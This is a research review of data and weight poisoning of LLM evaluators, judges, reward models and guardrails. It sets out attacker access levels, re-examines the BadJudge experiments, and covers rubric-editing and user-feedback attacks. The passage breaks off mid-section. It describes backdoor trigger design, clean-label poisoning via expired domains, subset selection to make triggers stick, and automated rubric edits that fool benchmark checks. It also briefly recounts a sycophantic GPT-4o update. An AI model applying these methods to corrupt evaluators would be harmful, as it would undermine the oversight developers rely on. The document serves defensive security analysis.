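# Poisoning an Evaluator Model: Threat Models Graded by Access to Training Data

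## Evaluator models and how poisoning changes their verdicts

An evaluator model is a language model that scores, compares, classifies or ranks text written by other models or people. The literature also calls it a judge, and the model it evaluates the candidate. Developers use evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write, such as essays and advice, has no answer key. Poisoning means corrupting an evaluator through its training data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. A poisoned judge can grade almost everything sensibly while giving the attacker's entry the top mark.

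### What evaluators return

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, in which a model with weights $\theta$ takes $n$ texts and a context $C$, containing the instructions and criteria, and returns a verdict $R$. The verdict on a single text is absolute, typically a score out of five or ten. For two texts it is a choice between them, and for more it is a ranking. Developers and buyers compare candidate models on benchmarks and leaderboards, which usually use scores and choices.

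There are two ways of getting such a judge, as Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, explain. A developer can take a general-purpose model and put the criteria in its prompt, and can change them tomorrow. Or the developer can train a reward model, an evaluator whose scores will be used to train another model. Its training data are pairs of answers to a question $q$, where someone has marked one answer, $a^+$, as better than the other, $a^-$. Training adjusts the scoring function $R$ to lower the loss

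$$-\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores both answers alike, the loss is 0.69; if it puts the better answer two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. Nobody has to write down what "better" means. The model picks it up from the pairs, so whoever supplies the pairs has a good deal of say over the verdicts.

Prompted judges can also supply a training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge answers true or false for each criterion on a weighted checklist, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. If three criteria weigh 3, 1 and 1, an answer that meets only the two lighter ones earns 2/5, or 0.4. If the judge wrongly marks the heaviest one as satisfied too, the reward rises to 1.0, and the error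 can't be detected from the reward alone.

A guardrail model returns a label instead of a score. It screens what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot sends back, and marks each text safe or unsafe. Some guardrails add a middle category, such as "controversial" in Qwen3Guard, a model with openly released weights. A reranker takes the initial set of documents fetched by a search system and sorts them by relevance to the query. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) lists web search and question answering as the main uses of rerankers. In question answering, the top documents often go straight into a chatbot's answer.

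These forms overlap. Sorting answers by score produces a ranking, and Sun and colleagues found that choices derived from a judge's scores matched its direct choices about 89% of the time. A corrupted score therefore tends to corrupt rankings and choices too.

### How developers make an evaluator, and where outsiders get in

Nearly every evaluator begins as a base model, which learns during pretraining to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. No developer reads all of that text. Anyone who can publish a web page might contribute to it, but they do not control what the developer's software collects.

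Fine-tuning comes next, on a much smaller set of examples that show the model how to judge. An example usually contains an instruction, an answer and a score or preference, sometimes with a marking guide and a model answer. The examples come from many sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a family of reward models from public preference pairs gathered from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Human annotators verified a small part under a strict protocol, language models did most of the remaining checking, and the team trained on 26 million pairs. In the large automatic stage, the team kept a pair without relabelling it if their best reward model so far was already confident about the preference. This is a sensible way to filter out labels that look wrong, but it is probably a much weaker check on a pair in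 which the better answer really did win but also contained an odd phrase.

Labels can come from models as well as people. Qwen (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on over 1.19 million examples, some from human annotators and some synthetic, and had several of its own language models vote on labels for the unlabelled ones. So a stranger may have written the text of a training example while a model set its label, and an attacker might tamper with either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also raises the possibility that, where companies pay outside contractors to write or grade examples, an attacker could join the contractor's staff.

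Many developers skip some of this work by downloading a finished model from a public repository, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Whoever made the download controlled every earlier stage of its development. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A flaw in one popular component could therefore appear in many judges.

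### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model and its parameters.

Changing an evaluator's training data can noticeably change its verdicts. In a design experiment, not an attack, Qwen doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set. The guardrail became more permissive and moved some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. A reviewer can find a shift like this because it shows up on ordinary inputs. A backdoor, by contrast, is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, such as a rare word, a writing style or a sentence pattern.

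Suppose that a small share of the training answers contain some unusual word, and that all of them carry the top score. The judge lowers its error on those examples by associating the word with the top score. Nothing in the clean examples counteracts this, because the word never occurs in them. The trained judge therefore grades normally unless the word appears, in which case it gives the top score. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first formal study of backdoors in judges, writes the training objective as the sum of two corresponding parts, the average error over the dataset and the average error over the altered examples.

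A backdoor is a spurious association planted in a model on purpose. Developers already work to prevent accidental ones. For its guardrail, Qwen paired dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as a question about how to make a cake, so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. If 1,000 examples out of 100,000 carry the trigger, the poison rate is 1%.

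### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the evaluator gives the verdict the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is how well the evaluator judges inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same, since a visible drop invites inspection. Measuring it requires a standard of correctness. Tong and colleagues used exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, so their clean accuracy measures agreement with another judge rather than correctness itself.

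To illustrate the two numbers, suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and an attacker wants it to give fives. A tester takes ten answers with trusted reference scores, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and runs both sets through the judge before and after poisoning.

| Answer | Reference score | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger added | After, no trigger | After, trigger added |
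|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before poisoning, the judge matches the reference on eight of the ten untriggered answers, so its clean accuracy is 80%. After poisoning, it matches on seven, so its clean accuracy falls to 70%. The poisoned judge gives a five to nine of the ten triggered copies, an attack success rate of 90%.

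The backdoor accounts for only seven of the nine fives. Answers 9 and 10 were good, and the healthy judge also gave them fives, with or without the trigger. The success rate was therefore already 20% before any attack, and the poisoning added 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points. The backdoor raised to a five seven of the eight answers that the healthy judge would have scored lower.

The starting rate can be much higher than that. In one of their case studies, Tong and colleagues poisoned a guardrail so that it would classify unsafe text as safe. The success rate rose from 45.03% to 82.87%, so the attack accounts for only about 38 points of the final rate. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%. A high starting rate also limits how much an attack can raise it. If a candidate already gets the lowest mark 70% of the time, an attacker who wants it to get low marks can gain at most 30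 points.

Another useful comparison is between triggered and untriggered inputs to the same poisoned model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, reports success rates for both. In the invented example, the poisoned judge gives two fives to the untriggered answers, the same as before, so the extra fives come from the trigger. If it had given seven, the judge would simply have become more generous, with or without the trigger.

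### The candidate has to produce the trigger

With an ordinary chatbot backdoor, the attacker can type the trigger into the prompt. NIST observes that, among attacks on predictive systems, only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. The second requirement is harder to meet with a judge, because it usually reads another model's output and someone has to get that model to write the trigger.

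The attack is easy for someone who owns a candidate, such as a company with a model on a leaderboard. The attacker fine-tunes that model to include the trigger in everything it writes. Tong and colleagues did this by putting the trigger into all of the candidate's training examples, then checked by hand that the model always produced it. The attacker needs to do nothing more, because the candidate's answers to benchmark questions all contain the trigger, and the poisoned judge gives them the top score.

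The attacker may instead want to lower a competitor's score. The judge must then link the trigger to the lowest score, and the competitor's model must output the trigger. In the scenario Tong and colleagues tested, the attacker releases a corrupted adapter and the competitor installs it without knowing what it does. This is much harder for the attacker, who must corrupt the judge and also get the competitor to install a particular file, and Tong and colleagues call it less practical.

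Guardrails and rerankers are more exposed to triggers because the text they judge often comes from a person. A user can put a trigger in a message to a chatbot, and a website owner can put one on a page, without having to corrupt a second model.

Poisoning a reward model can also corrupt the candidate, because the candidate is trained on its rewards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks by Shi and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr in which a few altered examples teach a reward model to misjudge text that contains a trigger phrase. The trigger then also affects the model trained on those rewards, and retiring the reward model later would not undo this.

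### Ordinary bias is something else

Judges have biases even when nobody has poisoned them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines position bias as favouring an answer because of its place in the order, and self-preference as favouring the judge's own outputs over those of other models. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers.

The size of these biases depends on the judge and the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges and found values below 0.011, close to zero, for all of them, though it used only one marking guide and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most favoured longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, favoured shorter ones.

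A candidate's developer can exploit this sort of bias without touching the judge, for instance by making the candidate's answers longer. But so can everyone else, and a tester can look for the bias by swapping the order of two answers, or padding one with filler, and checking whether the verdict changes. Only those who know a backdoor's trigger can exploit it, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious change to try. The distinction is less clear when the trigger is a writing style, since a judge poisoned to favor a style looks much like one that developed the same preference without poisoning. A comparison with the same judge trained without the altered examples would settle the question, but outsiders seldom have one. Attackers can also mislead an unpoisoned judge at the time of use with text written to sway it, but this isn't poisoning because it leaves the model unchanged.

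### Threat models

An attack's success rate means little unless we know what the attacker needed to be able to do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. NIST classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack occurs.

In one possible threat model for the invented five-point judge, the attacker wants the judge to give the attacker's own candidate a five. The attacker knows that the developer fine-tunes on a certain public dataset, but not which base model the developer uses. The attacker can submit answers with scores to that dataset, and has time for 500 submissions.

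Researchers state the amount of poisoned data both as a share of the dataset and as a count of examples, and the same share can mean very different counts. A poison rate of 1% is 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, which one determined person could perhaps manage, but 260,000 in the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork reward models.

Attackers differ most in their access to the training data, which consists of three permissions: to write the text of training examples, to set their labels, and to choose which examples to alter.

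## Three permissions that grade an attacker: inputs, labels and choice of examples

Tong and colleagues grade attackers by which of the three permissions they hold. An attacker with minimal access can only write the text of some training examples. Partial access adds control of the labels, and full access also lets the attacker choose which examples to alter. In their experiments, attacks generally succeeded more often as access grew.

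### The real situations behind the levels

Minimal access represents web poisoning, in which the attacker publishes pages in the hope that a developer will collect them to train a future base model. For example, the attacker can buy an expired web address that a published dataset still points to and put new text there. The attacker doesn't control whether the page is collected or what score it gets, but can guess the score. If the attacker writes an excellent answer that contains a trigger, they can expect an honest grader to mark it highly, and Tong and colleagues count this as minimal access. Researchers call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning because every altered example still has a correct label.

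Partial access represents a malicious annotator. This level is based on hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, for which an annotator wrote an instruction, two language models answered it, and the annotator marked the better answer. A malicious annotator could therefore tamper with the text and the label, but could not choose which examples the developer trained on.

Full access represents poisoned weights, as when a developer downloads a judge or an adapter that an attacker has uploaded. Tong and colleagues also include insider sabotage, hacking and the corruption of federated learning, in which several parties train one model by sending in updates. They describe these settings as impractical but severe. However, downloading a stranger's model is not unusual. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese,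 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that AI development depends heavily on public datasets and third-party models that no single organisation can fully vet.

### What each permission allows

Suppose a training set has $N$ examples, each with a text $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and let $S$ be the set of altered examples. Input access lets the attacker replace $x_i$ for the examples in $S$. Label access lets the attacker replace $y_i$ for the examples in $S$. Subset choice lets the attacker pick $S$, which is otherwise determined by chance or by someone else.

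A judge's training text includes the instruction, the answer and the rubric (the written marking criteria). An attacker who can write the instruction may be unable to change the answer, so input access consists of several smaller permissions.

Label access also depends on what the developer does afterwards. If a second grader or another model relabels the example, the attacker's label may never reach training.

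Subset choice lets an attacker avoid poisoning examples that already have the target score. Suppose 100,000 examples have scores from 1 to 5 in equal numbers, and an attacker adds a trigger to 1,000 of them and gives each a five. If the 1,000 are picked at random, about 200 already had a five. The quality of those answers can account for their scores, so the judge can fit them without using the trigger. An attacker with subset choice can pick 1,000 examples that all had lower scores, which makes the trigger the best explanation for every five among them. Tong and colleagues used subset choice this way in their full-access experiment.

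Subset choice means something slightly different when the attacker adds new examples instead of altering old ones. It then refers to control over which of the new examples end up in the training data. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who injects ready-made preference pairs into public datasets. This attacker knows which pairs are bad but may not control which of them a developer keeps. Subset choice has the same meaning in the web-poisoning case, where the attacker needs the crawler to collect the page.

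### Knowledge, quantity and timing

Two attackers with the same permissions can know very different amounts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, distinguishes three degrees of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. A website owner who has read the judge's marking criteria can predict fairly well which answers will get a five, which partly makes up for not being able to set the score.

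The poison rate, $|S|/N$, is also independent of the permissions. A website owner with thousands of pages may alter far more examples than an annotator who rates twenty pairs. But the permissions affect how many examples the attacker needs to poison. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned examples than backdoors made by attackers who can set the labels.

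*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they occur during pretraining, during fine-tuning or when the model is in use. An attacker could have input access at either training stage, but in practice the minimal level mostly arises in pretraining, when nobody attaches scores. Tong and colleagues simulated it by altering answers in a judge's fine-tuning set, where every example has a score. In pretraining there is no separate label to withhold from the attacker, because the model learns to predict the words of the page itself. It is therefore unclear how well results at the minimal level carry over to pages that a crawler collects, and they could overstate or understate the threat.

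### All eight combinations

An attacker either has or lacks each permission, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Tong and colleagues name three of them. For the other combinations, the holders listed below are illustrations, not documented attackers.

| Inputs | Labels | Choice of examples | Level | A plausible holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | – | A company that only submits answers for a finished judge to score |
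| Yes | No | No | Minimal | A website owner whose pages a developer may collect |
| No | Yes | No | – | A hired grader who scores whatever answers arrive |
| No | No | Yes | – | A data manager who picks examples for others to rewrite or regrade |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | An annotator who writes examples and rates them |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | An engineer who can edit any answer, while the scores sit in a locked file |
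| No | Yes | Yes | – | A quality checker who can open any example and overrule its score |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | The maintainer of the whole dataset |

The data manager can do nothing alone, because choosing which examples to alter is useless without permission to alter them. None of the three permissions covers deleting examples, but a manager who could also do that could plausibly shift a judge's verdicts. Qwen's guardrail became more permissive when its developers changed only the mix of safe and unsafe examples.

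A real attacker's access can also fall between two rows. Someone who buys an expired web address knows exactly which entries in the published dataset will change, and can choose among the addresses for sale. This is a limited form of subset choice, although Tong and colleagues list the case under minimal access.

One combination clearly outranks another if it includes every permission in the other and at least one more, because the stronger attacker can then copy anything the weaker one does. This rule ranks 19 of the 28 possible pairs of combinations. The hired grader and the website owner form one of the nine pairs it leaves unsettled. The website owner can put an unusual word into answers that lack it, which the grader can't do, but has no way to make anyone give a five to a bad answer. Each can mount an attack that the other can't, so which of them is more dangerous depends on the dataset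 and on what the attacker wants.

The same goes for the quality checker and the annotator. Both can set labels, but only the checker can pick the examples and only the annotator can write the text. Tong and colleagues avoid such comparisons because their three levels form a single chain. But a developer who uses that chain as a checklist might overlook the quality checker.

### Controlling the data and controlling the weights

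Tong and colleagues define full access as control of the data, but the situation they use to illustrate it involves control of the weights. The maintainer of a dataset may hold all three permissions without controlling a model's weights. The developer still chooses the base model, runs the training and perhaps mixes in clean data from elsewhere.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without putting poisoned examples in the victim's training data. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on text-generating models, includes BadEdit, a method that modifies the weights directly. An attacker who used it on a judge and uploaded the result would be in the top row of the table above, with no permissions, despite having more control over the finished model than most attackers in the other rows.

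A corrupted participant in federated learning doesn't fit the definition either. This attacker controls one party's data and updates but has no access to anyone else's examples. Vassilev and colleagues classify sending malicious updates as control of the model.

The full-access experiment poisons data and then trains a model on it. An attacker who uploads a poisoned model could also edit the finished weights directly, so the experiment probably gives a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve. The victim may never be able to reconstruct the attacker's methods. Reese and colleagues concentrated on inspecting models after training, because organisations that acquire a model from someone else can often see little or none of its training data.

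### How NIST and BackdoorLLM divide the same ground

For predictive systems, which return a class or a number, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the data the model receives in use, and the source code; the ability to query the model; and the label limit. The label limit is a restriction under which attackers can change training examples but not their labels, as when someone submits a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software labels it.

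Li and colleagues sort attacks on language models into four classes: data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden-state attacks and chain-of-thought attacks. Hidden-state attacks steer the model's internal activity as it runs, and chain-of-thought attacks tamper with the reasoning steps in its prompt.

| What the attacker can do | Tong and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
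| Write training text | Input access | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| Set its labels | Label access | Training data control without the label limit | Data poisoning |
| Choose which examples to alter | Subset choice | No separate term | No separate term |
| Change the weights | Grouped with full access | Model control | Weight poisoning |
| Change the training code | No separate term | Source code control | Weight poisoning |
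| Write what the finished model reads | Treated separately, as control of the candidate | Testing data control | Chain-of-thought attacks |

Only Tong and colleagues treat choosing examples and altering them as separate permissions. The other two schemes put the weights in their own category, a distinction that the three-level grading blurs.

NIST's list for generative systems is shorter and covers control of training data, the model and outside resources, plus the ability to query the model. It omits the label limit, so it doesn't distinguish a website owner from an annotator. A judge is usually a generative model doing a predictive task, so NIST's longer list for predictive systems seems to fit poisoning better.

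Li and colleagues also rate how practical each class of attack is, with high for data poisoning, medium for weight poisoning and chain-of-thought attacks, and low for hidden-state attacks. Their description of data poisoning gives the attacker full control over the training process. No website owner has that control, so the high rating shouldn't be applied to web poisoning.

### A user whose ratings become training data

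Chatbots often let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers may train on the results. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what a malicious user could do with only this access. The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the answer. So the user can only write prompts that sometimes produce the answer they want, and give it a thumbs-up when it appears.

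Such a user has label access, though only over their own conversations. They write the prompt but not the answer, so they have at most half of input access. They choose which conversations to rate, but not which ratings the developer keeps.

The hh-rlhf annotator was in almost exactly this position, and also wrote instructions and rated answers that models had written. Tong and colleagues call that partial access, but Hillel and colleagues call their user "unprivileged", in contrast to earlier studies in which the attacker controlled both the query and the response.

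Tong and colleagues mostly put triggers in answers, which neither of these people can write directly. When they had full access but put the trigger in the instruction instead, the success rate was 60%, compared with 93.75% for answers.

As a benchmark for a privileged attacker, Hillel and colleagues inserted prompts, false answers and approving ratings directly into the data. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the trained model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials. They report that hundreds of ordinary user interactions can also be enough to implant a false claim, although they simulated the interaction logs rather than attacking a live service. They targeted chatbots, not judges, but a developer could train a reward model on the same ratings.

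User ratings can influence a deployed model even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more eager to please. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

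### Someone who edits only the rubric

When a judge takes its criteria from a rubric in its prompt, whoever maintains that rubric can also change its verdicts without altering any training data or weights.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested how far this can go. Their judge reads two answers and picks the better one according to a rubric $R$. The developer checks the rubric on a benchmark, then uses it on a different set of questions, the target. Let $A(R, D)$ be the share of pairs in dataset $D$ on which the judge agrees with human preferences. An edited rubric $R'$ causes what they call preference drift if

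$$A(R', \text{target}) < A(R, \text{target}) - \tau$$

and

$$A(R', \text{benchmark}) \geq A(R, \text{benchmark}) - \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest drop that counts as drift and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In other words, the judge gets worse where the developer isn't looking and stays about as good where the developer is.

The team searched for such rubrics automatically. A language model rewrote the rubric over many rounds, and the search kept versions that held up on the benchmark while disagreeing with people on the target. The attacker needs no access to the judge's weights, but does need to run the judge repeatedly and to have small samples of both kinds of question with reference labels. These were the results on fresh examples for the main judge, Qwen3-14B:

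| Test | Benchmark accuracy, original → edited rubric | Target accuracy, original → edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

The largest drops are 9.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. Since the judge chooses between two answers, random guessing would score about 50%, and the worst harmlessness result is not far above that. In both cases benchmark accuracy rose slightly, so a developer relying on the benchmark would have mistaken the edit for an improvement.

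Some of the helpfulness drop is probably not due to the attack. When the team generated rubrics at random, without any feedback on performance, target accuracy on Ultra-Real still fell by 4.7 points, about half as much as under the attack. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, likewise reports that safety judges are sensitive to wording changes not intended as attacks. The directed search accounts for nearly all of the large harmlessness drop, since random rewriting lowered accuracy there by only 2.4 points.

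Reading the rubric wouldn't necessarily help, because human and model reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. One edited harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest course, which sounds cautious but led the judge to favour refusals of harmless requests. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark cut the 9.5-point drop to 4.3 points but left the 27.9-point drop unchanged.

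The three permissions don't cover an attacker who edits the judge's rubric. This attacker would share the top row of the eight-row table with a company that only submits answers. Al Masoud and colleagues classify rubric editing as a training-time attack, even though the judge undergoes no training. It isn't poisoning in the strict sense, because restoring the old rubric restores the old verdicts.

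Restoring the rubric does not repair a model that has already learned from those verdicts. Ding and colleagues trained other models using the judge's choices as preference labels. On the target questions, models trained on labels from the edited rubrics won only 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons against models trained on labels from the original rubrics. The rubric editor, who had no access to the labels in the judge's training data, thus gained indirect access to the labels used to train the next model.

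## One judge poisoned at each level of access: the BadJudge experiments

Tong and colleagues compared minimal, partial and full access by training the same judge many times, giving a simulated attacker different permissions each time. The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. One training run took about five hours on four graphics cards.

### The judge, the candidate and the test

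The training data were 100,000 examples from Feedback Collection, a public dataset for training judges. Each example includes a rubric, which describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth a 5. The judge learns to write a paragraph of feedback and then a score. All five scores are equally common.

The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B to include the trigger in every answer and used it as the attacker's candidate. The judge then scored the candidate's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions for chatbots. With so few questions, each answer accounts for 1.25 percentage points.

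Tong and colleagues tried three triggers. The rare-word trigger is a meaningless two-letter token at the start of the answer. For the style trigger, a paraphrasing model rewrites the answer in biblical style, and for the syntax trigger, another model gives it an unusual sentence structure. They consider style and syntax more realistic because they are less conspicuous, but their own samples make this hard to accept. In one style sample, advice to a school principal about two quarrelling maths teachers ends with an appeal to "put on the whole armour of God for the battle". In the syntax version of the same advice, students benefit from "a mixture of both traditional and traditional approaches".

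Clean accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o-mini. Before any attack it was only 42.5% (34 of 80 answers), compared with about 20% for a judge that picked scores at random. Because the healthy judge disagreed with its reference more often than it agreed, clean accuracy is a weak test of whether poisoning did any harm. Both models did give the candidate's answers low scores, with averages of 1.6 to 1.7 from GPT-4o-mini and mostly between 1.3 and 1.8 from the healthy judge.

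### What the attacker altered

At the minimal level, the team drew a random subset of the training examples and added the trigger to the answers that already had a five, leaving the labels unchanged. At the partial level, they added the trigger to random examples and set their labels to five. At the full level, they added the trigger only to examples that had scored below five and raised their labels to five.

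The stated poison rate was 10%, or 10,000 examples, but only about 2,000 examples in a random subset of 10,000 would already have a score of five. Tong and colleagues do not say whether they drew a larger subset to reach 10,000, so the minimal attack may have used fewer poisoned examples than the others, in addition to requiring less access.

Some of the unchanged labels at the minimal level may also have become incorrect. Adding a stray token to an excellent answer hardly affects its quality, but clumsily rewriting the answer to add a style or syntax trigger can make it mediocre while its score remains five. For those triggers, the experiment is only roughly a test of clean-label poisoning.

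When the team changed a label, they changed the score but not the feedback. The published sample pairs a score of five with feedback that the advice to the principal lacks a detailed plan. A judge trained on such examples could learn to criticise an answer and still give it full marks.

Tong and colleagues call the full-access condition weight poisoning, but they used the same fine-tuning as at the other levels, on data that were still 90% clean, and did not edit the weights directly. An attacker preparing a corrupted judge for upload could poison any share of the data and choose the training settings. Al Masoud and colleagues describe this condition as full control over the weights that victims receive, which is accurate for the scenario but overstates the control tested in the experiment.

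### Raising the attacker's own score

The attack counts as successful when the judge gives a triggered answer a five. These are the results for all nine combinations of access and trigger, with the average for each level:

| Access | Trigger | Average score, before → after | Share of fives, before → after | Clean accuracy after (42.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Rare word | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 55.0% |
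| Minimal | Style | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Minimal | Syntax | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
| Minimal | Average | 1.42 → 1.64 | 0% → 0.4% | 51.3% |
| Partial | Rare word | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Partial | Style | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Partial | Syntax | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Partial | Average | 1.70 → 3.09 | 4.6% → 40.0% | 37.9% |
| Full | Rare word | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
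| Full | Style | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full | Syntax | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Full | Average | 1.68 → 4.54 | 3.3% → 81.3% | 34.6% |

The average success rate rises with access, from 0.4% to 40.0% to 81.3%, and Tong and colleagues conclude that attacks become more severe as access increases. But the 40.0% average for partial access doesn't describe any single attack well, since the three success rates behind it are 10%, 25% and 85%.

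BadJudge also reports in its abstract that an attacker with minimal access achieves a "20% score inflation". This figure seems to come from the rare-word trigger, which raised the average score by about one point, or 20% of the five-point maximum. The judge still rated the answers poor and gave a five to only one of the 80. With the other two triggers, the average score fell slightly and no answer got a five. Averaged over all three triggers, the gain was 0.22 points, about 4% of the maximum.

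The style trigger is the clearest exception to the pattern. It worked better under partial access than under full access, with 68 answers receiving fives compared with 50. Seven of those 18 extra fives could reflect the higher starting rate in the partial run. Clean accuracy also fell to 23.8% in that run, so the judge had become much worse at scoring ordinary answers, and some of its fives may have come from a general tendency to give high scores rather than from the Biblical style. Tong and colleagues did not report how often the poisoned judge gave fives to untriggered answers, which would have let them check this.

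The rare-word result under full access is more convincing. Clean accuracy was still 45.0%, and a judge that gave everything a five could hardly have matched GPT-4o-mini that often, because GPT-4o-mini's own scores averaged about 1.6.

### How noisy the numbers are

The "before" columns show roughly how noisy the results are. They describe an unpoisoned judge, so the attacker's level of access should not affect them. Yet the style trigger's starting rate is 0% in the minimal row, 13.8% in the partial row and 5.0% in the full row, a difference of up to 11 answers out of 80. Noise of that size can't explain the 93.8%, but it is larger than the whole effect on the success rate at the minimal level.

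Tong and colleagues state that their main results are averages over three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, but the results appear to come from single runs. An average over three runs of 80 questions should move in steps of about 0.42 percentage points. Every success rate in the main results is a multiple of 1.25, allowing for rounding, as a single run would produce. Their list of training settings also gives only one seed. If these are single runs, the results include no estimate of how much a second run would differ.

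Clean accuracy has the same problem. With 80 questions, a measured value of 42.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the rise to 55.0% in the first row is not good evidence that poisoning improved the judge. The falls to about 25% are too large to dismiss as sampling error. Tong and colleagues report an average change of −2.56 points across the main experiments, but the 18 figures they tabulate, nine for the attacker's own model and nine for a competitor's, average −5.6.

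### Lowering a competitor's score

In the competitor experiments, the attack succeeds when a triggered answer gets a score of 1. The competitor's model was the attacker's candidate model, reused to save computing time. It was weak, so the unpoisoned judge already gave 61% to 81% of its answers a 1.

| Access | Share of ones, average of three triggers, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 64.2% → 70.4% | 6.3 points |
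| Partial | 68.8% → 96.3% | 27.5 points |
| Full | 72.9% → 97.5% | 24.6 points |

Label access clearly helped here, but choosing the subset added almost nothing. The final rates under partial and full access differ by one answer in 80, and the gain was larger under partial access, where the starting rate was lower. Tong and colleagues present one attack's 100% rate as a sign of severity, but the unpoisoned judge already gave that model a score of one 68.8% of the time.

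The minimal attack with the rare word backfired, lowering the share of ones from 68.8% to 45.0% and raising the competitor's average score from 1.49 to 1.84. The style and syntax triggers, which had failed to raise the attacker's own score at this level, lowered the competitor's, adding 20.0 and 22.5 percentage points to the share of ones. It may be easier to push a poor answer down to a one than up to a five. Clean accuracy fell in all nine competitor experiments, by 9.9 points on average.

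### Choosing between two answers

The team also trained judges to choose the better of two answers, using a companion dataset called Preference Collection. The judge compared an answer from the attacker's candidate with one from Gemma-9b-it, a Google model, and the attack succeeded when the judge chose the attacker's answer.

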